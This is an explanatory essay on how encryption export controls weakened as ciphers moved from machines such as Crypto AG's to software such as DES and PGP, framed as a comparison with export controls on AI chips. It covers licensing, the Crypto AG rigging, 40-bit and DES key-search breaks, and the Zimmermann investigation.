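# How the move of encryption from hardware to software weakened export control, and whether AI compute could follow

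## How export licences worked when encryption was a machine

Until the 1980s, strong encryption mostly came as machines, modules and chips, and governments licensed its export much as they licensed other military goods. In the 1990s it became software that anyone could copy, and by 2000 the United States had given up most of its licensing. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems still need scarce chips, and the United States licenses the export of those too. The question is whether that control could weaken in the same way, and what would cause it.

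In AI, training is the computation that produces a model from data. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. Both use AI compute, meaning processing capacity, which developers of the most capable models get from thousands of specialised chips. A chip that exceeds a performance threshold in the US rules is called a controlled chip and needs an export licence. The weights are useless without chips to run them on, but they are easy to copy because they are a file.

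### Ciphers, keys and the things that run them

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back. The key is the secret setting that the two correspondents share. If the method is "move every letter forward in the alphabet by some number of places", the number is the key, and an eavesdropper needs at most 25 tries to find it. Modern ciphers use keys made of bits (ones and zeros), and the number of bits is the key length. Each added bit doubles the work of trying every key. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Diffie and Landau (2000) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to find as a 40-bit key.

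An encryption method is mathematics, which engineers can implement in hardware or software. In hardware, gears or circuits carry out the method, so anyone who wants to encrypt needs the physical device. Software is written as source code, the form of a program that people can read. A general-purpose computer, one that can run any program, can turn that code into a running program and do the cipher machine's job, so nobody has to ship the machine.

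The CX-52 was one of the first cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG. The Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020) compares it to a cash register. The operator sets a letter on a dial, pulls a lever and reads the encrypted letter off the edge of a disk. Six wheels on the front control the substitution, and their settings are in effect the key. Two embassies that wanted to correspond this way each needed a machine, which they had to get from a supplier.

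### What a licence involved

An export licence is the government permission required to send a controlled item, program or piece of information to a foreign country or person. The United States first restricted trade with enemy countries in 1917, and peacetime licensing developed after the Second World War. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the Export Control Act of 1949 let the executive branch decide what needed a licence, run the system and punish violations, largely without public comment or court review.

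An American company that wanted to sell fifty cipher machines to a foreign ministry around 1980 would first check whether they were on a control list. They were on the State Department's munitions list, the US list of military items, which included cryptography of every kind. The regulations later spelled this out as systems, equipment, assemblies, modules, integrated circuits, components and software, so parts were controlled as well as complete machines. Before 1983, every export of cryptography needed its own licence, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996).

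The company would then apply, stating the product, the foreign recipient and the intended use. The State Department made the decision, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking service, advised it on anything to do with ciphers. Approval came with conditions, typically that the ministry would not re-export the machines or hand them to a third party. The company had to write those conditions into the sales contract and take reasonable steps to enforce them. The crates travelled with an export declaration, which a customs officer could check against the licence and the contents.

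The exporter faced criminal and civil penalties for breaking the rules. Enforcing the rules against the foreign buyer was harder. The US government could bring charges in an American court and seize the buyer's US assets, refuse the buyer all further exports, or ask the buyer's own government to step in. The exporter could also sue for breach of contract. The National Research Council called these mechanisms cumbersome, uncertain and slow, but said the government did use them.

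Most goods that an army needs are not weapons. Diffie and Landau mention vehicles, clothing and copying machines, and observe that a government which blocked all such sales would have little international trade left. For these dual-use items, goods with civilian and military uses, the Commerce Department ran a separate and milder system. It mostly restricted categories of product and countries of destination, where the munitions rules required approval of each customer. The National Research Council set the two systems side by side as they stood in 1996, and the main differences were these:

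| | Munitions list (State Department) | Dual-use list (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| What puts an item on the list | Inherently military character, by broad category, whatever the buyer's purpose | Performance figures |
| Time allowed for a decision | No limit | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high likelihood of diversion to a banned country |
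| Equivalent goods on sale abroad | The department may ignore them | The department must consider them |
| Appeal to a judge | No | Yes |
| Regular review of the list | No | Yes |

The row on goods available abroad probably mattered most for what came later. Congress first asked licensing officials to consider foreign supply in 1969, and only for dual-use items. Under the munitions rules, the State Department could refuse a sale on military grounds even if the customer could buy an equally good machine elsewhere.

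According to Diffie and Landau, ciphers counted as munitions because cryptography after the Second World War was, like nuclear energy, almost entirely a military technology. Civilians had only a few insecure voice scramblers, which were nowhere near serious military equipment. The government therefore classed all cryptography as a munition, regardless of how it worked or who it was for. Later it tried to separate military from civilian ciphers by strength, but this never worked well, because a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

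### Why machines were easy to license

The system suited the trade of the time. Only a few companies made cipher equipment, and their best customers were governments. This made it easy to name the end customer, which later became the most awkward requirement. A manufacturer that sells ordinary goods through layers of resellers may not know who finally gets them, but when a foreign ministry ordered cipher machines, the maker knew who the end customer was. Approval took weeks or months, which commercial buyers found intolerable but which presumably surprised ministries less. Diffie and Landau argue that in 1950 a ban cost American companies little, because they had few foreign customers to lose.

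Export control was also easier because cipher machines were physical goods. A customs officer who opened a crate of them could see that they were machines of some sort, and could hold the shipment until someone identified them. A buyer who wanted another machine had to go back to the maker or set up a workshop to copy it. The same applied to spare parts, repairs and training. US munitions licences covered services and technical data as well as products, so even long after the sale, a buyer caught breaking the terms risked losing upkeep for the machines it already had.

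American licences did not cover machines from other countries, so Washington wanted its allies to refuse the same sales. They coordinated through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, from 1949 to 1994. Its members, which were the United States, most of western Europe and a few other allies such as Japan, kept common lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Even sales between members could require a burdensome approval. But COCOM had no treaty behind it. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only one of the 17 members, the United States, controlled what happened to its goods after the first sale.

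Enforcement was patchy. In the worst scandal, in the early 1980s, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer controls for machine tools, which helped to make Soviet submarines quieter. The firms shipped the equipment openly. The Norwegian trade ministry listed it as spare parts for a civilian plant, and its Japanese counterpart registered it as older models that the COCOM lists did not cover. Border checks depend on an accurate description on the form, even for a physical object like a machine tool.

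Soviet organisations competed for the Western computers that got past export controls. Galeev and Sastry report from Soviet archives that a truck factory, military production plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all try to get the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding each other. They describe COCOM both as having worked and as having had mixed results. The competition seems to be the better evidence that it worked, because even after smugglers had evaded the controls, the country had one computer where it wanted several.

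### Hagelin and Crypto AG

The best-documented case of control over cipher machines happened mostly outside the licensing system. By about 1950, most countries were using the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin's machines, according to *Operation RUBICON*, a detailed history by the founders of Crypto Museum, a Dutch online museum of cipher equipment. Hagelin made his fortune from the M-209, a hand-cranked field machine. A typewriter factory in Syracuse, New York, built about 140,000 of them for the US Army during the Second World War. His sales fell sharply after the war, and in 1947 he sold 54 machines.

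Sweden treated cipher machines as armaments, and its signals intelligence service would not approve sales that Hagelin wanted to make to Indonesia, Turkey and Egypt. He began moving his work to Switzerland in 1948 and opened Crypto AG there in 1952. Accounts of his reasons differ slightly. Crypto Museum mentions high taxes as well as the refused sales. Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair* emphasises Sweden's stricter idea of neutrality. A declassified NSA history cites a Swedish law that allowed the government to take over inventions it needed for defence. On any of these accounts, Sweden's controls drove him to a more lenient country, and Sweden lost most of its say over what he sold, long before encryption could be copied as software.

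The United States had a similar problem, because US export law governs goods, technology and services under American jurisdiction, and Hagelin was a Swede building machines in Switzerland. His new CX-52 had irregularly stepping wheels that defeated all existing methods for breaking his earlier machines. American intelligence therefore tried to make a private deal with him. William Friedman, the leading US Army codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin's since the 1930s, proposed that Hagelin sell his best models only to countries that Washington approved, with compensation of up to $700,000 for the lost sales. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation that draws on an internal history by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), dates the handshake agreement to a dinner in Washington in 1951. According to Crypto Museum, American committees kept turning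 the proposal down while Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted it. The Americans also had leverage over Hagelin, because they could ruin his sales by releasing surplus M-209s onto the market.

Hagelin did not always keep to the understanding. By 1957 unsold CX-52s were piling up, and he secretly sold 347 CX machines to countries on the denied side. In November 1960 the CIA put the deal in writing. NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden could buy anything, and an attached chart set out what every other country could buy. Crypto Museum gives the price as $600,000 for lost sales plus $75,000 a year, while Miller gives $855,000 and $70,000. The agreement was more or less an export licensing regime, with a list of products and a list of destinations, but it had no basis in law and the CIA paid the manufacturer a retainer.

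Until the mid-1960s, the aim had been to keep good machines away from certain buyers. That changed when the machines became electronic. Crypto AG's engineers were used to gears and had almost no experience with circuits, so the NSA designed the ciphers for them. The basic component was a shift register, a row of electronic cells that each hold one bit. At every step, all the bits move along one place, the last bit drops out, and a combination of bits from chosen cells fills the empty cell at the start. The bits that drop out form a stream that looks random, which the machine mixes with the message. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a clever designer could choose the cells so that the stream still looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern.

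In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG for 25 million Swiss francs and took half each. Trustees and a Liechtenstein law firm hid the real owners. From then on the agencies influenced hiring and sales as well as design. Crypto AG made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. It sold to more than 120 countries. At times, including in the 1980s, its machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. These figures call for some caution because they come from the agencies that ran the operation and were proud of it. The basic story is solid, though. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) had no doubt that the CIA's history of the operation was authentic, but noted that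 it was often imprecise about Switzerland.

Influence over a supplier is a different tool from export licensing. Licensing controls who may have a machine, and a government that is refused one knows it and can look for another maker or start building its own. But a government with a rigged machine thinks it is safe and stops looking for alternatives. Rigging also required sales, and was more useful the more machines were sold. The CIA paid Hagelin $10,000 a year towards selling in unprofitable countries, so that they would buy machines whose messages the NSA could read.

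Licensing officials did not notice anything either. Switzerland required licences for Crypto AG's exports, and the company got them. After the story came out, Swiss prosecutors accepted that somebody had tampered with the devices but found no "deliberate and unjustified violation" of export control law, and the oversight committee thought that law was the wrong instrument for the affair anyway. Inspecting the machines did not help much either. In 1977 the company's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that the firm was building in weaknesses on German and American orders. The army's signals office did not get a suitable machine until 1982, from a neighbouring country, and a year later it could neither prove the charge nor rule it out.

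Crypto AG was apparently not the only company to sell weakened devices. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English digest of the committee's findings, Swiss intelligence told the committee in 2007 that many manufacturers built weaknesses into some customers' devices, and that American and allied agencies were behind the practice. The agencies would have found this hard to arrange if the trade had had thousands of suppliers. Crypto AG became less important as strong encryption spread online, and by 2018 the CIA had sold off what was left of the company.

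### Where control of hardware stopped

None of this worked against the countries whose messages Washington most wanted to read. In 1948 the Soviet Union changed all its cipher systems, and it supplied the new ones to North Korea too. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the United States could not read North Korean traffic for the rest of the war. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected its Western ties. In 1988 intelligence services from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact tried to get Crypto AG machines through third parties, perhaps to use them or to take them apart. The National Research Council wrote in 1996 that major powers tended to use "home-grown" cryptography, some of it unbreakable for all practical purposes, and that export controls on American products clearly could not stop them.

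So the controls worked best on governments that could afford cipher machines but had no industry to build them. There were many such governments, and reading their messages was very valuable. According to Miller, the CIA history suggests that American spies also learned much about the Soviet Union and China from other countries' dealings with them. Still, hardware control looks much less effective when judged by its effect on the Soviet Union than by its effect on Iran or Argentina.

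The National Research Council also distinguished encryption hardware from software. Hardware, it wrote, "can be controlled on approximately the same basis as traditional munitions". It saw several difficulties in controlling software. A floppy disk with an encryption program on it looks like any other floppy disk. The program can also leave the country over a telephone line without passing a customs officer. Each copy is perfect and costs almost nothing, so a single copy abroad can be reproduced without limit. A traveller can carry the underlying algorithm across a border in their head. The munitions list covered software and technical information as well as machines, so in law the same licence applied to all of them, but officials could see and stop the machines more easily.

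Engineers started replacing cipher circuits with software well before this became a problem for export control. In the mid-1970s, Motorola helped Crypto AG with a new machine and wrote the NSA's cipher as software for one of its standard microprocessors, the 6800. The engineers believed that nobody had implemented a cipher that way before. The US government's Data Encryption Standard of 1977 still called for hardware. Crypto AG's customers kept buying the program inside a box from a known manufacturer, and as long as they did, both the export licences and the rigging of the machines kept working.

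## How encryption became an ordinary computer program

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was a response to problems in the market that Crypto AG sold into. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) describes how, in the early 1970s, one company's equipment could not decrypt another's messages, and hardly any buyers could judge whether a machine was secure. The National Bureau of Standards, the US agency for technical standards, wanted a single cipher that it could test and certify for civilian use. It asked the public for proposals in 1973, received nothing usable and asked again in 1974. IBM then submitted a cipher from its own research. The NSA examined it, and the Bureau issued it as a federal standard in January 1977.

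The Bureau's conditions for the cipher suited a public standard but conflicted with export control. According to the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Implementing and Using the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1981), every user and supplier had to be able to get a complete description of the cipher, and it had to stay secure as long as the key was secret, even against someone who knew exactly how it worked. Crypto AG's rigged machines, by contrast, depended on customers not understanding the cipher they were using.

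### A hardware standard that anyone could program

The National Bureau of Standards' *Data Encryption Standard* (1977) required federal agencies to build the cipher in "hardware (not software) technology". A chip made for the purpose complied, as did a small dedicated processor with the cipher fixed in read-only memory. A program on a general-purpose computer did not comply, so an agency could write one for testing but needed a waiver before using it to protect real data.

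These rules covered only federal agencies with unclassified data to protect. A bank or a software company could use DES in any form, and the National Bureau of Standards encouraged private use. The Bureau also warned that DES devices and technical data about them fell under the munitions rules. But the 17-page pamphlet containing that warning also set out every step of the cipher, and anyone could order a copy from a government office in Springfield, Virginia. A competent programmer needed little else to write DES as software. The Bureau explained in 1981 that an algorithm can run on "anything that can be taught or programmed" to follow exact instructions.

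Schneier reports that this was an accident. He writes that the NSA thought DES would exist only as hardware, and would never have agreed to it had it known that people would get enough detail to write software. He adds that the NSA has, off the record, called DES one of its biggest mistakes. His account is second-hand and names no official, and the dates make part of it hard to believe. Leech and Chinworth's *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program* (2001) dates the NSA's approval of publication to January 1975, two years before the standard came out. The agency therefore knew that the text was coming, so any misunderstanding was probably about what readers would do with it. The government classified its next standard cipher, Skipjack, instead of publishing it.

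Secrecy might not have prevented software encryption for long. Leech and Chinworth, estimating the economic value of DES for the standards agency, assumed that without DES, industry would have agreed on its own cipher three to six years later. They needed an assumption like this for their calculation and did not test it, but it seems reasonable because banks already wanted to protect electronic payments. If so, publication brought software encryption forward by a few years.

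The Bureau still refused to accept software when it reissued the standard in 1988. Its successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accepted it on 30 December 1993. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1993) allowed agencies to run the cipher in software, hardware or any mixture of the two, although anyone who submitted a program for validation had to name the processor it ran on. In a February 1995 bulletin, NIST gave flexibility and lower cost as the reasons. By then companies had been selling DES programs for personal computers for years, so the revision mostly let federal agencies do what others were already doing.

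### Merkle's cipher for ordinary processors

Those programs were slow, because IBM had designed DES for chips. DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds, each with eight lookups in small tables and a reshuffle of the bits. On a chip built for DES, the eight lookups happen simultaneously, and the reshuffle takes almost no time because each wire simply runs to a different place. An ordinary processor does the lookups one after another and assembles the reshuffled bits piece by piece.

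In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wrote a paper called "A Software Encryption Function". The text survives in a posting by Gilmore (1989), *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*. Merkle wrote that most computers had no encryption hardware, and that people were using slow software versions of ciphers designed for hardware. Commercial encryption packages for the IBM PC and the Apple Macintosh typically offered both DES and the company's own cipher, and DES was often 50 to 100 times slower than that cipher. Merkle attributed some of that gap to bad programming of DES or to weak in-house ciphers, but he estimated that DES was inherently 5 to 10 times slower than an equally secure cipher designed for software.

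His main design, Khufu, uses only simple operations that an ordinary processor can carry out on 32 bits at once. It encrypts a 64-bit block as follows:

1. Split the block into a left and a right half of 32 bits each, and combine each half with 32 bits of key material.
2. Read the last eight bits of the left half as a number from 0 to 255, and fetch the entry with that number from a table of 256 entries, each 32 bits long.
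3. Combine the entry with the right half, by flipping every bit of the half where the entry has a one.
4. Rotate the left half so that different bits come last, swap the two halves, and go back to step 2.

After eight passes, every byte of the block has been used to pick a table entry, and the program switches to a new table. Merkle expected most users to run 16, 24 or 32 passes and then combine the block with the key once more. An eavesdropper does not know the tables, because the program computes them from the user's key before it starts encrypting. Each table takes up a kilobyte, compared with 32 bytes for a table in DES, but computers had far more memory by then than in the mid-1970s. Each lookup also depends on the results of earlier ones, which would slow down a chip designed to do eight at once, but a processor has to do them in order anyway.

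Merkle's method, Khufu, encrypted 4 to 8 million bits a second on a Sun 4/260, an office workstation. That is roughly one 300-page book every second. Khufu was new, and its security was less tested than that of DES, which had by then withstood twelve years of public attempts to break it. Merkle left the number of passes open because he expected a debate about how many were enough.

The paper also caused a public dispute. Xerox had shown it to government officials because it wanted a licence to export a program, and then decided not to publish. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports conflicting explanations for that decision. Xerox executives said that the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that it not appear, but also that NSA pressure had nothing to do with the company's decision. The NSA's spokeswoman could find no record of a review. John Gilmore,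 a San Francisco computer consultant who opposed the agency's restrictions, had heard that Xerox was afraid of losing the NSA as a customer.

One of the paper's reviewers had passed a copy to Gilmore. On 13 July 1989, Gilmore offered on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, to send a printed copy to anyone who paid $10. About twenty minutes later he posted the full text, which went out to more than 8,000 sites. He had offered the paper for sale because the munitions rules exempted published information that anyone could buy, and he argued that the paper now qualified. Markoff reported that Gilmore could not face criminal charges and that Xerox would not sue. Merkle, who according to Gilmore wanted the work released, wrote to the sites that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

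If the NSA did pressure Xerox, it used the kind of commercial leverage that American intelligence had once held over Hagelin. That leverage works on a company with something to lose, but Gilmore wrote, "Happily, however, I do not sell anything to the NSA."

### Why a cheap computer was enough

Merkle thought that the 56-bit key of DES was too short, and that lengthening it would cost next to nothing. A cipher's user pays for the passes through the loop, and a longer key need not add any. Khufu takes keys of up to 512 bits and runs the same loop for all of them. More generally, according to Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key. (Large AI models differ here, since the people who train and run them need heavy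 computing themselves.)

Netscape limited the export version of its web browser to 40-bit security because, according to the National Research Council, mass-market software with stronger encryption generally needed a munitions licence. The export version ran the same 128-bit cipher as the American one, and so needed just as much computing, but it sent 88 bits of every key unencrypted.

By contrast, an eavesdropper's work doubles with every bit added to the key. Finding a key of k bits takes up to 2^k tries, and about half that on average. In July 1995 Hal Finney, an American programmer, challenged others to decrypt a recorded Netscape session. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, found the key with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The search took eight days and covered slightly more than half the possible keys, according to Doligez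 (1995), *SSL challenge -- broken*. Another group had found the key about two hours earlier.

Netscape told Newsbytes (1995) that this was a great deal of equipment for one message, and put the computing time at about $10,000. Doligez disputed the figure and guessed that about 80 Pentium PCs would match the machines he had used. He thought the technical implications were close to zero, since everyone who understood the details already knew it was possible.

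Within months an MIT undergraduate, Andrew Twyman, broke 40-bit RC4 with a single computer, a briefcase-sized machine for graphics work. Golombek (1996), in *Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days*, passed on a press release from the manufacturer, which had a product to sell but showed its arithmetic. The machine cost $83,000 and took 7.7 days on average to find a key, which comes to $584 a key if the machine lasts three years. A year later Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (1997) that he had broken another 40-bit challenge in under three and a half hours.

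Twyman's program tried about 830,000 keys a second. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, so trying them all takes about 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer, so at the same speed the search would take 2^16 times as long, or about 2,750 years. For a 128-bit key, it would take about 10^25 years.

An attacker can easily split a key search across many machines by giving each a different range of keys, and twice as many machines finish in half the time. General-purpose computers are poorly suited to this work. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a $200 programmable chip could test 30 million DES keys a second, which made it 1,000 times faster than a PC at about a tenth of the price. A $10 custom chip could test 200 million. Special hardware therefore remained very useful to codebreakers after ordinary users had stopped needing it for encryption.

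In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, showed this with a machine for breaking DES. Gilmore led the project. US officials had been saying that breaking a single DES message would take months on a multimillion-dollar network of computers, and EFF wanted to prove them wrong. DES was widely used; a count in late 1997 had found it in 466 American and 281 foreign encryption products.

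The machine was an ordinary PC connected to more than 1,800 custom chips. According to Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, each chip contained 24 search units, which decrypted a sample with one key after another. When a result looked like text, the unit stopped and the PC checked that key more strictly. The machine tested about 88 billion keys a second and solved a public challenge in 56 hours. It cost less than $250,000, most of it for one-off research and design. Blaze and colleagues had predicted that $300,000 of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours on average. At 88 billion keys a second the average is nearly five days, so their estimate was too low by a factor of more than thirty. Even so, DES offered little security if a small non-profit could find a key in five days.

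Six months later the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs on the internet, working together, found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. EFF's *Cracking DES* gives their combined speed as 245 billion keys a second. If the machine was still running at its 1998 speed, the PCs added less than two more such machines would have.

The times below are for trying every possible key. Twyman's computer attacked a different cipher, RC4, but Blaze and colleagues thought such differences were equivalent to at most about eight bits of key length.

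| Key length | MIT test, 1996 (830,000 keys a second) | EFF machine, 1998 (88 billion keys a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2,750 years | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | about 10^25 years | about 10^20 years |

The EFF machine was about 100,000 times as fast as Twyman's computer. That speed made 56-bit keys unsafe, but the machine would still need about 10^20 years to break a 128-bit key, which is billions of times the age of the universe. A billion EFF machines working together would need more than 100 billion years. Blaze and colleagues used the rule of thumb that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, better chips would take 108 years to make up the 72-bit difference between the two key lengths.

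Anyone who worried that 56-bit keys were too short could switch to a cipher with a longer key, or keep DES and encrypt everything three times with different keys, a method called triple DES. Either change might have required new equipment for someone using a cipher machine, but a computer user only had to run a new program, or run the same DES routine three times.

All of this assumes that trying keys is the best attack, but software often allowed a better one. In September 1995 Goldberg and a colleague, David Wagner, worked out how Netscape's browser generated the random numbers for its keys. They could then recover a key within a few hours on a single workstation, and a longer key would not have helped.

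### Getting the key to the other person

Even with a fast cipher on a personal computer, two correspondents still had to agree on a secret key. Embassies could send one by courier, but strangers on a computer network could not. Public-key methods, which researchers outside government developed in the 1970s, solve this problem with a pair of related keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt a message with it, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt the message.

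The drawback of public-key encryption is that it is slow. Every known method could be attacked with mathematical shortcuts that were quicker than trying all the keys, so Blaze and colleagues advised making public keys at least ten times as long as those of an ordinary cipher. Keys that long require arithmetic on numbers with hundreds of digits, which was far too slow for encrypting whole messages on the personal computers of the time. Programmers solved this by combining the two kinds of cipher. Their programs pick a random key, encrypt the message with a fast ordinary cipher, and use the recipient's public key only to encrypt that random key. A 128-bit key is just 16 bytes, so the slow step takes the same time however long the message is. PGP, a free program that appeared in 1991, worked this way on an ordinary PC.

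## How PGP and other free programs spread abroad

Philip Zimmermann, a software consultant in Boulder, Colorado, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. According to Garfinkel's *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*, the programmer Charlie Merritt spent most of a week in November 1986 teaching Zimmermann the fast arithmetic behind RSA, a public-key method that three MIT researchers had invented in 1977. Zimmermann then took nearly five years to finish the program.

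Zimmermann hurried to release PGP because of an anti-crime bill that the US Senate was considering in the spring of 1991. One sentence in the bill said that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could get the plain text of messages when the law allowed it. The sentence was a nonbinding "sense of Congress" resolution, but many people read it as the beginning of a ban on encryption that the FBI could not break. Zimmermann wanted people to be using encryption before Congress could restrict it. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," he told the Internet Hall of Fame. The resolution failed shortly after PGP came out.

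Zimmermann missed five mortgage payments while he wrote PGP, as he recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001). A week before the release he learned that several big companies were backing a rival standard for encrypted email, and he briefly considered giving up. The rival used 56-bit DES, which he thought was too weak.

PGP compressed each message before encrypting it, and its RSA keys could be up to about a thousand bits long. The weak part was Bass-O-Matic, a fast cipher Zimmermann had designed to encrypt the message itself. Garfinkel reports that it was not secure. The NSA's computers could probably read messages encrypted with the 1991 release, although Stay (1997) writes in *Cryptic Controversy* that they could not. But Zimmermann had released the source code, so anyone who found a flaw could fix it.

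### The first copies

On 5 June 1991 Zimmermann gave PGP 1.0 to two friends. Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an online service that political activists could reach from all over the world. Kelly Goen posted it to a Usenet group for source code and uploaded it to many bulletin boards, computers that people dialled into by telephone to exchange files. Adam Back (1995), a British student who had collected the story second-hand, writes in *PGP timeline FAQ* that Goen allegedly drove from one pay phone to the next with a portable computer and a list of bulletin board numbers, in case the government tried to stop him.

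At Zimmermann's request, Goen labelled the Usenet posting "US only". The label was only advice to readers, though Zimmermann thought it controlled where Usenet sent the posting. Usenet copied the program to its foreign sites along with everything else.

It is not clear when the first copy of PGP reached another country, but by the autumn of 1991 programmers in several countries were already rewriting the program. Zimmermann had expected to leave PGP alone for a while and catch up on paid work, but volunteers around the world were asking to help.

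In the manual for version 1.0, the *PGP User's Guide* (1991), Zimmermann promised not to export PGP where the State Department's rules forbade it, and disclaimed responsibility if others did. In the same manual, he asked readers to give the program to all their friends and upload it to as many bulletin boards as possible. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread worldwide, but could not say so during the criminal investigation because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent.

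### Versions from Amsterdam and New Zealand

PGP's development moved abroad mainly because of a patent. RSA's inventors had patented their method in the United States, and a company called Public Key Partners controlled the licences. It threatened to sue Zimmermann if he distributed PGP again, and he agreed to stop. Lawyers for the related company RSA Data Security wrote to universities and online services demanding that they delete their copies of PGP. The patent did not apply elsewhere because, Back explains, most countries require inventors to apply before they publish, and RSA's inventors had published first.

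The next version therefore came from outside the United States. In *PGP 2.0 Announcement*, Lankester (1992) reported that engineers in Europe and New Zealand had written it with "design guidance" from Zimmermann. Lankester released it in Amsterdam on 3 September 1992, and Peter Gutmann released it in New Zealand. A server at the University of Milan was offering it by 7 September.

The engineers replaced Bass-O-Matic with IDEA, a cipher from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, and a French team supplied new compression routines. The RSA part ran more than twice as fast. Version 2.0 also worked on several kinds of Unix machine, the Commodore Amiga and the Atari ST, and could display its messages in German, Russian and four other foreign languages. Because this first version of PGP with a sound cipher came from abroad, American officials would not have stopped it even if they had caught every finished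 copy leaving the country.

American programmers still took part. Hal Finney, who later set the Netscape challenge, worked on version 2.0 from the United States. Zimmermann left him out of the acknowledgements in his *Author's preface to the book* (1995), and later explained that Finney lived within easy reach of US prosecutors. The omission may not have hidden much, because the manual for version 2.3a, *PGP User's Guide Volume II* (1993), had already credited Finney by name. *Zimmermann's PGP* (1993), a press profile, describes another helper, Colin Plumb, a Toronto student who had found PGP on a computer network and written Zimmermann a fan letter. A year later, Plumb was sleeping on a small mattress in Zimmermann's computer room. By November 1994, the date Zimmermann put on the preface, very little of his original code was left.

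PGP 2.3a came out in New Zealand in July 1993. According to *Where to get PGP* (1994), thousands of bulletin boards, commercial services and internet archives around the world carried it. An American who downloaded it could not legally send it back abroad, because the munitions rules also covered imported encryption.

MIT settled the patent dispute in 1994. RSA Data Security let PGP use RSA as long as the program did the calculations with the company's free library, and MIT became the official American distributor. Distributors tried to keep foreigners out. One Colorado bulletin board, for instance, gave encryption software only to callers who qualified under the export rules, but they could apply online and download it on the same call. Back said new releases left the country within minutes.

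The settlement caused a new problem abroad, because RSA's library came with a licence that forbade export. In Norway, Ståle Schumacher took MIT's latest code, replaced the library with Zimmermann's older arithmetic routines, and released the result as an international version. From then on, Americans and foreigners each had a legal version of nearly the same program.

### The investigation of Zimmermann

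Zimmermann remembers that US Customs became interested shortly after version 2.0 came out. Reason's *Code Blues* (1994) dates the first visit by Customs agents to February 1993. That year a federal grand jury in San Jose, California, began investigating whether the spread of PGP had broken the Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the munitions list. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison and a fine of a million dollars. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* reported that Zimmermann could expect a sentence of 51 months.

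The alleged export was the Usenet posting of June 1991, which Zimmermann had not made himself. According to The Ethical Spectacle (1995), his lawyers expected prosecutors to argue that he should not have released the program at all, because he could have foreseen that somebody would put it online and that it would leave the country. On this theory, a programmer, unlike an exporter of cipher machines, could become an exporter without knowing it by giving a program to a friend.

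The rules were also unclear. Many software developers thought the exemption for published information, which Gilmore had relied on in 1989, covered a free program that anyone could download. But the munitions list named cryptographic software, so on another reading PGP needed a licence no matter how many people already had it. Stay sets out both interpretations, and no court chose between them in Zimmermann's case.

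Zimmermann testified to a House subcommittee on 12 October 1993. On his lawyer's advice he would not answer questions about the investigation, but he argued against the export rules in general. In *Zimmermann testimony to House subcommittee* (1993), he said that PGP had spread "like a prairie fire". He also said that he had written it from published research, and that somebody elsewhere could and would have done the same. In November 1994, when he came home from a speaking tour in Europe, a Customs agent at Dulles airport near Washington took him aside, searched his luggage and questioned him at length about exporting PGP.

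The San Jose prosecutor's office closed its investigation of Zimmermann on 11 January 1996, when the prosecutor, William Keane, wrote in a fax that it would not prosecute him. The office told the press that it would not prosecute anyone over the 1991 posting and would not discuss its reasons. There had been at least one other suspect. In *News Release*, Zimmermann's lead lawyer, Dubois (1996), thanked a colleague for defending a second person for free, but still declined to name the second person.

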